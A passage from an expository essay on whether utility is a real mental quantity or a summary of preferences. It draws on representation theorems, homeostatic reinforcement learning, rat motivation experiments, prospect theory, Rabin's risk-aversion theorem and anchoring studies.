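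We can also measure her beliefs differently, by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft paper, uses 9 and 1 to explain Zynda's example. She then believes to degree 6.4 that the taps will run and to degree 4.6 that they won't. These degrees aren't probabilities, even on a stretched scale, because they add up to 11, while certainty has a value of 10. They also don't work with the usual rule, which would value the bottle at 6.4 × 10 + 4.6 × 10 = 110 if we considered the two possibilities separately, but at 10 × 10 = 100 if we treated the single glass as a certainty.

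The new measure therefore needs a new rule. For each possibility, multiply the utility by the degree of belief and then subtract the utility:

Taps: (6.4 × 20 − 20) + (4.6 × 0 − 0) = 108

Bottle: (6.4 × 10 − 10) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 90

The results are always nine times the ordinary expected utilities, so both rules rank her options the same way in every choice she could make. We therefore can't tell from her preferences which measure of belief is hers.

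Zynda suggested that what is real in a person's beliefs is at most what all the representations that fit her preferences have in common, which he took to be the order in which she ranks things as more or less likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this order alone leaves out facts that explain how people behave. Nobody needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. But choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes some thought, presumably because those two probabilities are so close.

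*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that realists can accept Zynda's mathematics without giving up these facts. The paper compares his example to a change in how we write lengths. If we lay a two-metre plank and a three-metre plank end to end, we add 2 and 3 to get 5. We could instead write each length as a power of ten and multiply 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000. The planks don't change, and one is still one and a half times as long as the other, though we now have to express that ratio differently. Similarly, Zynda's measure and rule may just be another way of writing ordinary probabilities and the ordinary rule.

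This reply needs a way to distinguish the same mind described in a new notation from a different mind. The paper's test is roughly whether we can convert the beliefs and the utilities separately, each by its own fixed formula, without changing any preferences. Zynda's example passes this test, but another kind of example, in which an outcome's utility depends on the circumstances, fails it. Suppose a second woman believes to degree 0.75 that the taps will run. They tend to fail in hot weather, so water has 1.6 times its usual utility for her when they fail and 0.8 times when they run. Relying on the taps is then worth 0.75 × 16 = 12 to her, and the bottle is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10.

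| | Belief that taps run | Belief that taps fail | Value of relying on taps | Value of bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12 | 10 |
| First woman, Zynda's version | 6.4 | 4.6 | 108 | 90 |
| Second woman | 0.75 | 0.25 | 12 | 10 |

The two women would make the same choice between any two plans for getting water that day. But no single formula can convert the first woman's utilities into the second's, because the utility of the same glass has to be multiplied by 0.8 in one case and 1.6 in the other. If utility is a real quantity, the women have different minds, while on the constructive reading their utilities are two descriptions of the same preferences.

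### When people don't fit the theorem

Meacham and Weisberg also argue that the theorems make a poor account of actual minds, however we connect the two. If we claim as a matter of fact that the utilities in the theorems are people's real desires, then people's preferences have to meet the theorems' conditions, and experiments show that they often don't. People also do things that are hard to reconcile with maximising anything. Some drive three extra miles for cheaper petrol and spend more on the extra fuel than they save. Many would cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

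We could say that these people get an extra thrill from large percentage discounts, but if we count every impulse, habit and bias as utility, we can no longer distinguish what someone wants from what stops her from getting it. Utility then becomes, in Meacham and Weisberg's phrase, "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". A dieter who gave in to temptation would have done what had the most utility for him, so we couldn't explain his regret by saying that he acted against what he wanted more.

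Weaker factual claims don't help much. If the theorem describes people only approximately, theories with different decision rules describe them better. If it describes only the minds people would have with perfectly consistent preferences, we have no evidence for it, because we have never observed such people.

The alternative is to define utility as whatever the theorem assigns. A definition can't be refuted, but we would then need a reason to think that this number has anything to do with desire. Advice to maximise expected utility would also be pointless, since anyone who had utilities in this sense would already be following it. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the glass of whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. If rationality only requires that his behaviour fit some utility function, Jones has done nothing irrational, because a consistent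 puritan would behave the same way.

This argument doesn't show that utility is unreal. It also doesn't refute the constructive reading if that reading's defenders claim only to summarise preferences. Meacham and Weisberg think that the notion of graded desire comes from everyday psychology, and that psychologists will have to find out what, if anything, it corresponds to.

### Starting from utilities

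Easwaran reverses the direction of the representation theorems, starting with probabilities and utilities and working out what an agent should prefer. He combines a very limited principle about when one act is clearly better than another with cases in which the agent should be indifferent. If she should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she should prefer A to C.

For example, suppose gamble A gives her two glasses of water if a fair coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. B gives her one glass on heads and none on tails, and C gives her none on heads and one on tails. A is better than B on heads and just as good on tails, so she should prefer A to B. Since heads and tails are equally likely, she should be indifferent between B and C. She should therefore prefer A to C, even though C is better on tails.

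Easwaran proves that the preferences he adds at each stage never contradict earlier ones. With some natural assumptions, he gets all the preferences that expected utility theory requires, and some more. He derives the consistency of preferences from the probabilities and utilities, whereas representation theorems assume it. His theory can also leave some options unranked, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood, if they are too different to compare.

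On this approach, utilities can explain why a preference is mistaken. Jones's desire for the whisky gives him a reason to drink it, so pouring it away is a mistake. But Easwaran asks what people should prefer given their utilities, without trying to show that people have them. His theory therefore makes the realist reading coherent and useful but gives no evidence for it.

### Do economists need the mind?

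Economists have had a similar dispute. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) summarises their view that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, treat two theories as the same if they imply the same choices, and aim to represent choices as the maximisation of something.

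Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind. They reply that no science has to stick to one kind of evidence forever. People couldn't see microbes, for example, until they built microscopes. Even if choices were the only evidence, economists could still use them to learn about states of mind, just as archaeologists use pots and pans to develop theories about how people lived.

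The philosopher Daniel Hausman has raised another objection, which is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If a woman pours away a glass of clean water because she thinks it is poisoned, she hasn't revealed that she would rather go thirsty than drink clean water. We can't tell what she prefers until we know what she thinks is in the glass.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that economists want to explain prices, purchases and the effects of policies, so they have no use for a difference between two theories that agree about every choice anyone could make. But suppose the two women learn from official records that the taps run on 60 per cent of such days, and both adopt this figure. The first woman already believed it, so she still relies on the taps. For the second, relying on the taps is now worth 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, while the bottle is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 16 =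 11.2, so she switches to the bottle. An economist who wants to predict what happens when a water company publishes its records therefore has a practical reason to care about what is in their minds.

But the two women make different choices once new information arrives, so a behaviourist can say that the two theories never agreed about every possible choice. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, makes a related objection. Functionalists identify a mental state by what produces it and what it leads people to do. According to the paper, functionalist hypotheses therefore reduce to hypotheses about which outputs follow which inputs, and there is no sharp line between mentalism and its rivals.

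This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show from choices alone that utility is real. It matters less if we can find evidence about what happens between input and output. Dietrich and List warn against replacing psychology with brain science, since a mental state need not match one simple process in the brain. Still, brain measurements could show whether many different choices depend on the same internal quantity or on separate ones that look alike from outside.

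### Four tests for an underlying number

If a researcher claims to have found the number behind someone's preferences, we can require that number to do four things that a summary of those preferences need not do.

First, it should predict new choices. Anyone can find numbers that fit ten consistent choices after the fact, so the test is whether they also fit the eleventh. Predicting a different kind of choice is harder and more informative, for example using a curve drawn from gambles to predict which sure things a person will swap. Passing this test isn't enough, however, because we could also predict the cash machine's behaviour very well by treating it as a conscientious teller.

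The number should also stay the same across contexts, unless something that matters to the person has changed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Emily, who can't decide between a red mug and a blue one and buys the red one almost at random. Soon afterwards she refuses £1 to swap it for the blue one. If her utilities depend only on the mugs, they have changed. The notes suggest that she also cares about giving up things she owns, in which case her utilities may have been the same all along. Both explanations fit her behaviour, so researchers have to decide beforehand which differences to count as relevant, as they do with Jack's circular preferences.

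A quantity in the mind would also have to put unlike goods on a single scale. If a person compares water, music and money by one quantity, she should choose a glass of water that scores 6 over a song that scores 5, even if she has never faced that choice before. Someone who always puts safety first and looks at price only to break ties can still rank every car in a showroom. But no discount would make up for a small loss of safety, so she isn't trading the two off on a common scale. A single number could fit her choices among those cars without measuring anything she uses to compare them.

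Finally, if utility is a real cause of choice, changing it should change what people choose. Raising the number for tea should make a customer choose tea more often, whatever else is on offer. A shop's till roll records her purchases perfectly, but altering its figures won't change what she buys next week. If utility only summarizes her preferences, it can't cause them to change, because a change in utility is just a change in those preferences. Researchers would still have to rule out other ways of changing her choice. They might only have made her reach more often to the left, where the tea happens to be, without making her value it more, so they need to check that she still reaches for the tea when they move it to the right.

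## Can one unchanging function produce desires that come and go?

A woman who drinks four glasses of water at breakfast and wants no more may be very thirsty by noon if she goes running in the sun. If her utility depended only on how many glasses she had drunk that day, her utility function would have to change between breakfast and noon, because a fifth glass adds nothing at breakfast and a lot after the run. The function can stay the same if the state she values includes the condition of her body.

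### Making the body part of the state

We can measure the water in her body, in glasses above some low level, instead of counting the glasses she has drunk. Suppose that levels 0 to 5 have the total utilities of the original schedule: 0, 10, 16, 19, 20 and 20. After breakfast she is at level 4, where another glass adds nothing. On her run she sweats out three glasses and drops to level 1, where another glass adds 6. She wants water again because her level has changed, even though the schedule is the same.

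Economists call the utility of the glass state-dependent because it varies with her condition, but the utility of each complete world state, which includes how thirsty she is, stays the same.

Moods and convictions are harder to account for than thirst. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that a hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. Some models of learning treat hunger as a fact about the agent's environment, but Juechems and Summerfield doubt that moods and moral attitudes can be treated the same way. A utility function over world states can include them, since a world state covers what goes on in people's minds. But if becoming a vegetarian counts as a change in a person's condition rather than in her utility function, it is hard to say what would count as a change in the function.

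### Stable tastes and hidden capital

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) present the most ambitious version of this idea in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone. When people's behaviour changes, they argue, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes rather than in tastes.

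In Stigler and Becker's theory, people get utility from things they produce with goods, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music, and not directly from the goods they buy. Marshall had said that when a man wants more music the more he hears, his tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker say that he has built up "consumption capital". Suppose an hour of listening gives a novice one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three. The novice needs an hour to produce a unit and the experienced listener only twenty minutes, so the experienced listener consumes more appreciation, even if both value it equally.

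With heroin, past use destroys capital. Suppose each dose at first gives a user two units of euphoria, and he takes two doses to get four units. Later each dose gives him only one unit, so he settles for three units and takes three doses. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, but his taste for euphoria hasn't changed. The explanation works only if he is reluctant to give up euphoria when each unit takes more heroin. If he settled for one unit instead, he would cut down to one dose.

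The obvious objection is that this method can reconcile any behaviour with constant tastes. Nobody can observe a unit of music appreciation or measure a person's stock of euphoric capital, so an economist can assume whatever kind of capital, and whatever rate of growth or decline, fits the person's purchases. Stigler and Becker complain that explanations based on changing tastes have "endless degrees of freedom", but explanations based on hidden capital have nearly as many. They concede that their hypothesis is in one way "trivial", since it only tells economists to apply their usual reasoning as widely as possible, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful it is.

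They do make some predictions. For example, a tax on a harmfully addictive good should reduce addicts' use only slightly, while a tax on a beneficially addictive good should reduce use a lot. But they also suggest using people's sensitivity to price to tell harmful addictions from beneficial ones. An economist can't use the same fact both to classify heroin as harmful and to confirm the prediction about harmful goods.

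To make the method testable, researchers would need to write down the function beforehand and measure or alter the hidden condition without relying on the behaviour they want to explain. They could then predict that restoring the condition will restore the want. If the runner had as much water in her body at noon as at breakfast and still drank eagerly, the explanation in terms of body water would be wrong. This kind of test is much easier to run on bodily needs than on a taste for music.

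### Drive as a distance from a set point

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) propose a function for bodily needs that combines two older ideas. One is homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to certain values, called set points. The other is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward.

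Theories of reinforcement learning usually take reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin note that this can be circular, because reward is supposed to explain what animals seek but is defined as whatever they seek. They avoid the circularity by defining reward in terms of the body. An animal's drive is the distance between its bodily state and the set point, and the reward from an outcome is how much it reduces that drive.

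In a simplified case, suppose h is the amount of water in an animal's body, the set point is 10, and the drive is (10 − h)². A drink raises h by 2.

| Water before the drink (h) | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The negative of the drive is the total utility of each bodily state, and the reward from a drink is its marginal utility, the change it makes in that total. Under one fixed function, the same drink is very rewarding when the bodily state is at 4, slightly rewarding at 8 and unpleasant at 10.

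Each reward is a difference between levels, so the rewards also sum to zero over a round trip. An animal that goes from 4 to 6 by drinking gains 20, then loses 20 if sweating brings it back to 4.

The drive also has a zero, at the set point. A physiologist could locate this point, because small increases in water stop being rewarding there. But it needn't be a natural zero of utility, since adding 30 to every value of the drive would leave the rewards unchanged.

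Animals have several needs at once, so the full formula combines the distances from several set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁* is the set point for the first need, h₁ is its current level, and n and m set the shape of the function. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that lacks 2 units of water and no food has a drive of √(2⁴) = 4, so a drink that supplies the missing water has a reward of 4. If the animal also lacks 3 units of food, the same drink lowers the drive only from √(2⁴ + 3⁴) ≈ 9.85 to √(3⁴) = 9, for a reward of about 0.85. Hunger makes the water less rewarding even though the animal is just as short of it. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in real animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

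### Seeking changes and looking after the level

An animal that sought only reductions in drive might seem likely to neglect its health, because it could let itself get very thirsty and then enjoy a large reward for drinking. Keramati and Gutkin prove that this doesn't happen if the animal discounts the future. Let γ be a number below 1 by which it multiplies a reward for each step of delay, and let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be its drive at successive moments. Its total discounted reward is

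(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

which we can rearrange as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can get more reward only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. That means staying closer to the set point.

Suppose two animals start at h = 4. One drinks early and is at 8, 10 and 10 over the next three moments. The other waits and is at 4, 4 and 10.

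| | Later drives | Rewards | Total reward, γ = 1 | Total reward, γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks early | 4, 0, 0 | 32, 4, 0 | 36 | 34 |
| Waits | 36, 36, 0 | 0, 0, 36 | 36 | 9 |

Without discounting, both animals get 36, because the changes add up to the difference between the first and last levels, whatever happens in between. With discounting, the early drinker gets a much higher total.

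Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. This is true of an agent that gets its reward only from changes. An agent that cared directly about its level at each moment would prefer to drink early even without discounting, because its later drives would add up to 4 instead of 72.

The model also makes testable predictions. From h = 8, a drink of 2 units has a reward of 4, a drink of 4 units has 0, and a drink of 6 units has −12. Some rival models multiply the size of the drink by the degree of thirst, so they predict that a bigger drink is always more rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that an animal offered two things, one that brings it closer to the set point and one that takes it further away, will take the helpful one first.

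### Water the body has not yet absorbed

Thirsty animals usually stop drinking before their bodies have absorbed most of the water. If the value of the next mouthful depended only on the water already in their blood, they would drink far too much. The brain must therefore estimate how the water in the mouth and stomach will affect the blood once it is absorbed.

Keramati and Gutkin build part of this estimate into their model. They suggest that animals use the taste and feel of food and water to predict how much eating or drinking will reduce their drive, and that this predicted reduction is the reward. They cite a 1969 experiment by David McFarland in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and straight to the stomach for the other. Only the animals that got water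 in the mouth learned to peck the yellow key. But when McFarland divided the water between the two routes, the animals stopped responding after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

In the model, reward depends on the water's expected effect and satiation depends on its real effect, so water can end an animal's thirst without making it seek more. This also explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes as if it will feed them but doesn't. The utility function can therefore be fixed and correct even when the animal applies it to a mistaken estimate of its own condition.

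Animals also respond to needs that haven't arisen yet. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave rats a signal each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal but no alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in advance. We can explain this with a fixed function only if we apply it to the states an animal is heading for as well as the one it is in.

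### A cue that rats had learned to avoid

If value depends on a fixed function of bodily state, a change in the body should be able to turn something repulsive into something attractive, even before the animal has experienced it in the new state. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt.

The researchers fitted rats with tubes that could deliver liquid into their mouths. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, and then the rats received a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater and disgusted them. A second lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of the levers. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away when the salt lever appeared and sometimes pressed themselves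 against the far wall.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that make the brain respond as if the body were short of sodium. None of the rats had ever been short of sodium before. The next day the levers appeared again without any liquid. As soon as they saw the salt lever, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they went on ignoring the third lever.

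The rats didn't taste the salt again until after this test, and then they seemed to like it. They licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, which rats do when something tastes good, about 40 times as often as on any previous day. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the 9 per cent solution since the day of the test.

If the rats had stored only a value for the lever, based on their past experiences, that value would have been strongly negative and they would have had no reason to revise it. They must have remembered that the lever meant salt, and worked out how attractive it was from their current need. Robinson and Berridge say that desire is "recomputed at reencounter". In the simplified model, with sodium in place of water, one function produces both the disgust and the attraction. A dose of 2 units has a reward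 of −4 at the set point and 20 when the sodium level is 4.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier experiments that point the same way. Rats tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. When they later needed salt, they drank the bitter or sour liquid without salt in it, even if they had never tasted salt while deprived of it.

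It is less clear that the lever's new attraction reflected what the rats stood to gain. A metal lever contains no salt, and gnawing it had never produced any. A rat choosing the action with the best outcome would have left it alone. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that the sugar lever may have taught the rats to find levers attractive, which could have made the reversal easier. That doesn't explain why the third lever stayed unattractive, though. Salt may also be a special case, since wild animals often run short of it and rats may be born ready to seek it when they need it.

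### Foods that rats had to taste again

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine got a different result when they studied actions that rats had learned in order to get food. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment that Balleine published in 1992. He trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a new food, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. He then made some of them hungry and measured how much all of them pressed when no food came. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Rats in another group had already eaten the new food while hungry, and they did adjust their pressing when hungry again.

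Rats behave similarly when their hunger ends. According to Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learned to press for food while hungry don't press less when full until they have eaten that food on a full stomach. In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead of hungry, they worked harder for the sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

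*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports the same kind of learning in mice. Its main comparison used groups of 5 and 11 animals. Further groups of the same sizes helped separate the effect of tasting the sugar from that of being in the test chamber.

These animals seem to have used a stored value. Suppose a rat at h = 8 learns to press for a food that raises h by 2. The food has a reward of 4 there, and the rat stores this number. At h = 4, the same food has a reward of 20. If the rat worked out the value on the spot, it would press harder straight away. If it relies on the stored value, it will go on pressing as if the food were worth 4 until it eats the food at h = 4 and finds it is worth 20.

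Someone who believes in a fixed utility function could reply that the rat just lacks information. It knows that pressing brings pellets, but not how good pellets are for a hungry rat. Its utilities for bodily states may stay the same while its beliefs about pellets improve. The reply is reasonable because the experimenters controlled what the rats had tasted, and so have separate evidence of what they knew. Burton and Balleine also cite a finding that food-deprived rat pups don't look for food unless they have eaten while deprived before, which suggests that animals have to learn what relieves hunger.

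But the reply doesn't explain why the rats in the salt experiment didn't need such information. They had never tasted salt while deprived of sodium either, yet they approached the lever at once. Burton and Balleine explain the difference by distinguishing two processes. Reactions to a signal, such as approaching a lever that predicts salt, depend directly on the animal's current needs. Actions aimed at a particular result depend on how good that result was when the animal last experienced it. Burton and Balleine report that rats also change how hard they work for warmth or sex only after experiencing it in the new bodily state.

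If this is right, a number that predicts how eagerly a rat approaches a signal for food may not predict how hard it will work for the food, even when its body is in the same state. A single fixed function could still describe what is good for the rat's body, but at least some of the rat's actions would depend on stored values that are out of date. The two sets of experiments used different rewards and training, so a stricter test would measure both kinds of behaviour in the same animals, using the same reward.

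### Wants without a set point

People often eat dessert when they are full. To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward from very tasty food. In the simplified model, a helping that raises h from 10 to 12 has a reward of −4, but if T is 8, the reward becomes 4 and the person eats. If she then uses up the extra energy and returns to 10, her drive falls from 4 to 0, for another reward of 4. She is back in the state she started from, with a total reward of 8, so these rewards can't be differences between the utilities of bodily states. We could keep the fixed function by including the pleasure of eating in what she values. We would then need separate evidence for the size of the bonus, because otherwise we could explain any amount of overeating by making T larger. Keramati and Gutkin cite some such evidence, including experiments in which drugs that block the brain's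 opioids made tasty food less pleasant to people.

They admit that their theory covers only rewards that the body has a system to regulate, which leaves out novelty and social rewards. Their model can give money a value because money buys things people need, just as a light that predicts food becomes attractive. But many people with plenty to eat and a warm house still want more money.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire set points for other goals too, such as financial security or professional status. They cite a finding that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could easily earn more. This looks like a set point for the day's earnings rather than for wealth, since the driver starts again from zero the next morning.

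Curiosity and the love of art are harder to fit into the theory. A physiologist can measure the sodium in someone's blood without asking whether she wants salt, but nobody can measure how far she is from having seen enough paintings. And while a drink brings a thirsty person closer to a set point she already had, Wieser's book collector wants the next book more each time he buys one. We could say that he reaches one set point and then acquires another, further away. But for a fixed function to explain his behaviour, we would need to state in advance a rule for where the next set point will be.

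## Do people's valuations stay the same when the context changes?

Thirst makes a runner value water more, but this doesn't show that her utility function has changed, because the state of her body is different. Psychologists and economists have also tried to keep the person and the outcomes the same and change only how they present the choice. If people then rank the same outcomes differently, the number behind their choices isn't stable across contexts, unless they care about the presentation itself.

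### The same money as a gain or a loss

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave two groups of people a pair of imaginary problems. The first group had to suppose they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds, and the second 2,000.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Money received first | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sure option | gain 500 | lose 500 |
| Gamble | even chance to gain 1,000 or nothing | even chance to lose 1,000 or nothing |
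| Final sum, sure option | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Final sum, gamble | 1,000 or 2,000 | 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Share who gambled | 16% | 69% |

If utility depends on how much money people end up with, both groups faced the same choice. The groups contained different people, so nobody contradicted himself, but chance differences between the groups can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losses also matter more than gains of the same size, which Kahneman and Tversky called loss aversion. Suppose a gain of x has a value of √x and a loss of x has a value of −2√x. The sure gain of 500 is then worth about 22 and the gamble about 16, so people take the sure gain. The sure loss is worth about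 −45 and the gamble about −32, so they gamble.

Ruggeri and an international team (2020) repeated 17 of the original 20 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums to local incomes. This time everyone answered both problems in the pair, and the contrast between them appeared in every country. But across all the problems, 77 per cent of the effects were smaller than in 1979. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the choices, about half of which also fit expected utility theory. This comparison slightly favours prospect theory, because that theory permits everything that expected utility theory permits and more. As in 1979, the money was imaginary.

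Someone who believes in a utility function over world states could say that the two groups faced different states. A person who ends up with 1,500 after giving back 500 has suffered a loss, and she may mind that. The utility function can then still exist, but it has to include how she came by her money, so a sum of money no longer has a utility of its own.

### Rabin's theorem

Many people turn down an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110. Bernoulli would say that they value the $110 less than the $100 because it would come on top of what they already have. But under his logarithmic utility, only someone with total wealth below $1,100 should refuse this bet. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that any utility curve that bends sharply enough to explain why wealthier people refuse it has absurd consequences.

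Suppose a woman would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, her utility depends only on her total wealth, and her marginal utility never rises as she gets richer. If her wealth is W, her refusal means that

U(W + 110) − U(W) ≤ U(W) − U(W − 100)

Let the utility she would lose with the first $100 be 1 unit. Winning $110 then adds at most 1 unit.

Now suppose she has won $110. She would still refuse the bet, so another $110 would add no more than she would lose with $100. That $100 is the last part of the $110 she has just won, and since later dollars are never worth more than earlier ones, it accounts for at most 100/110, or 10/11, of what she gained. The second $110 therefore adds at most 10/11 of a unit, the third at most (10/11)², and so on. However large the prize, its total utility can't exceed

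1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 11 units

Losses grow as she gets poorer. The first $100 costs her 1 unit, and the second costs at least as much. When she is $200 down she would still refuse the bet, so a third $100 would cost her at least as much as a gain of $110 would bring. Dollars are worth at least as much to her there as they were at the start, so that gain is worth at least 1.1 units. The same reasoning applies every time she loses another $200. The ten losses that make up $1,000 therefore cost at least

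2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) ≈ 12.2 units

This is more than 11, so she would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars.

Almost nobody would refuse that bet. If utility depends on total wealth, any explanation of why people refuse the small bet also predicts that they refuse the large one. Rabin accepts that diminishing marginal utility probably explains much of people's caution about risks to their whole wealth, but he concludes that it has nothing to do with their caution about small bets.

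The theorem doesn't assume any particular curve, but it does assume that the person refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) emphasises. There is some evidence that rich people refuse such bets too. Collins, in *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, reports that 71 per cent of a bank's private clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, turned down a bet of this kind. Rabin also proves versions that require refusal over a smaller range of wealth. If a woman refuses an even chance to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then at $340,000 she must refuse an even chance to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. This holds even if her marginal utility stops falling above $350,000.

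Loss aversion avoids the absurdity. If losses count double, she refuses the small bet because the possible $100 loss counts as −200 and the possible gain as only 110. She accepts a bet to lose $1,000 or gain $2,500 because the loss counts as −2,000 and the gain as 2,500.

### What defenders of expected utility answer

Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, reply that Rabin refutes only the version of expected utility theory in which outcomes are amounts of final wealth. The theory's axioms don't specify what the outcomes are, so they can also be amounts of income. Rabin's argument doesn't apply to that version, because it depends on moving along a single utility curve for wealth, and a curve for income starts from zero however rich the person is.

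Cox and Sadiraj themselves point out an odd implication of this version, that people would put the same sum into risky investments whatever their wealth. They propose instead a function with two inputs, the wealth a person starts with and the income she then receives. This function can fit both caution about small bets and sensible behaviour about large ones. But it allows $1,500 to have one utility if she started with $1,000 and another if she started with $2,000. Cox and Sadiraj therefore keep the axioms by giving up the claim that each level of wealth has a single utility.

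Other defenders keep that claim and attribute the refusals to how people weigh probabilities. If people treat an even chance of winning as if it were slightly less than 48 per cent, they will refuse a bet to lose 10 or gain 11 even if every pound is worth the same to them. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin’s paradox*, tested this explanation with 77 students in Rotterdam, a few of whom played one of their choices for real money. At even odds, 88 per cent refused to risk losing €10 to gain €11. The researchers also measured how each student weighted probabilities. On average, a student needed a 63 per cent chance of the better prize to give it half the weight. When each student was offered the bet again at these better odds, 74 per cent still refused, though they should have accepted if probability weighting were the only reason for refusing.

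Bleichrodt and colleagues then offered the same final sums in two ways. In one version, students received a payment and could then bet on gaining €11 or losing €10. In the other, they chose between a certain €10 and a gamble that paid €21 or nothing, so they couldn't see any outcome as a loss. In the first version, 78 per cent refused the gamble, compared with 62 per cent in the second. The difference supports reference dependence, the view that people value outcomes as changes from a reference point.

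The difference is only moderate and the sample small, though. Most students were cautious even with nothing to lose, which Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute to the way people weight chances of gains. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 41 German students were offered bets to lose €100 or gain €110. Most refused when the experimenters described the bets as final sums, which ranged from about €3,000 to €110,000. So people can refuse such bets even when the word "lose" isn't used, and Rabin's argument depends on refusals like those at the high sums.

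### Prices that contradict choices

The way someone asks about a preference can also reverse it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 per cent chance to win $4 and a 1 per cent chance to lose $1
- a 33 per cent chance to win $16 and a 67 per cent chance to lose $2

People who choose the safer of two bets often put a higher price on the riskier one when they price each bet separately. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A likely explanation is that people setting a price start from the biggest prize and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing pay more attention to the chance of winning.

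A utility function should give the preferred bet both the higher number and the higher price. If choosing between bets and pricing them produce different rankings, a researcher who wants to measure a bet's utility has to decide which method to trust, and neither is obviously right.

Adding a third option can change choices too. Suppose one phone has a better battery and another has a better camera. If a shop adds a phone with the same good battery as the first but an even worse camera, more customers tend to choose the first phone, although hardly anyone buys the new one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. If a customer assigned each phone a fixed number, adding an inferior phone wouldn't change her choice between the original two.

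### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, argue that people's valuations can look orderly without resting on stable preferences. In one study, they showed business students wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment worth between $10 and $100. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security number (a US government ID number) as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each item at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each item, with real purchases at stake.

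The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Almost all students, however, offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the cheaper one. Each student's prices were sensible relative to one another, but digits that had nothing to do with the products helped determine how high the prices were.

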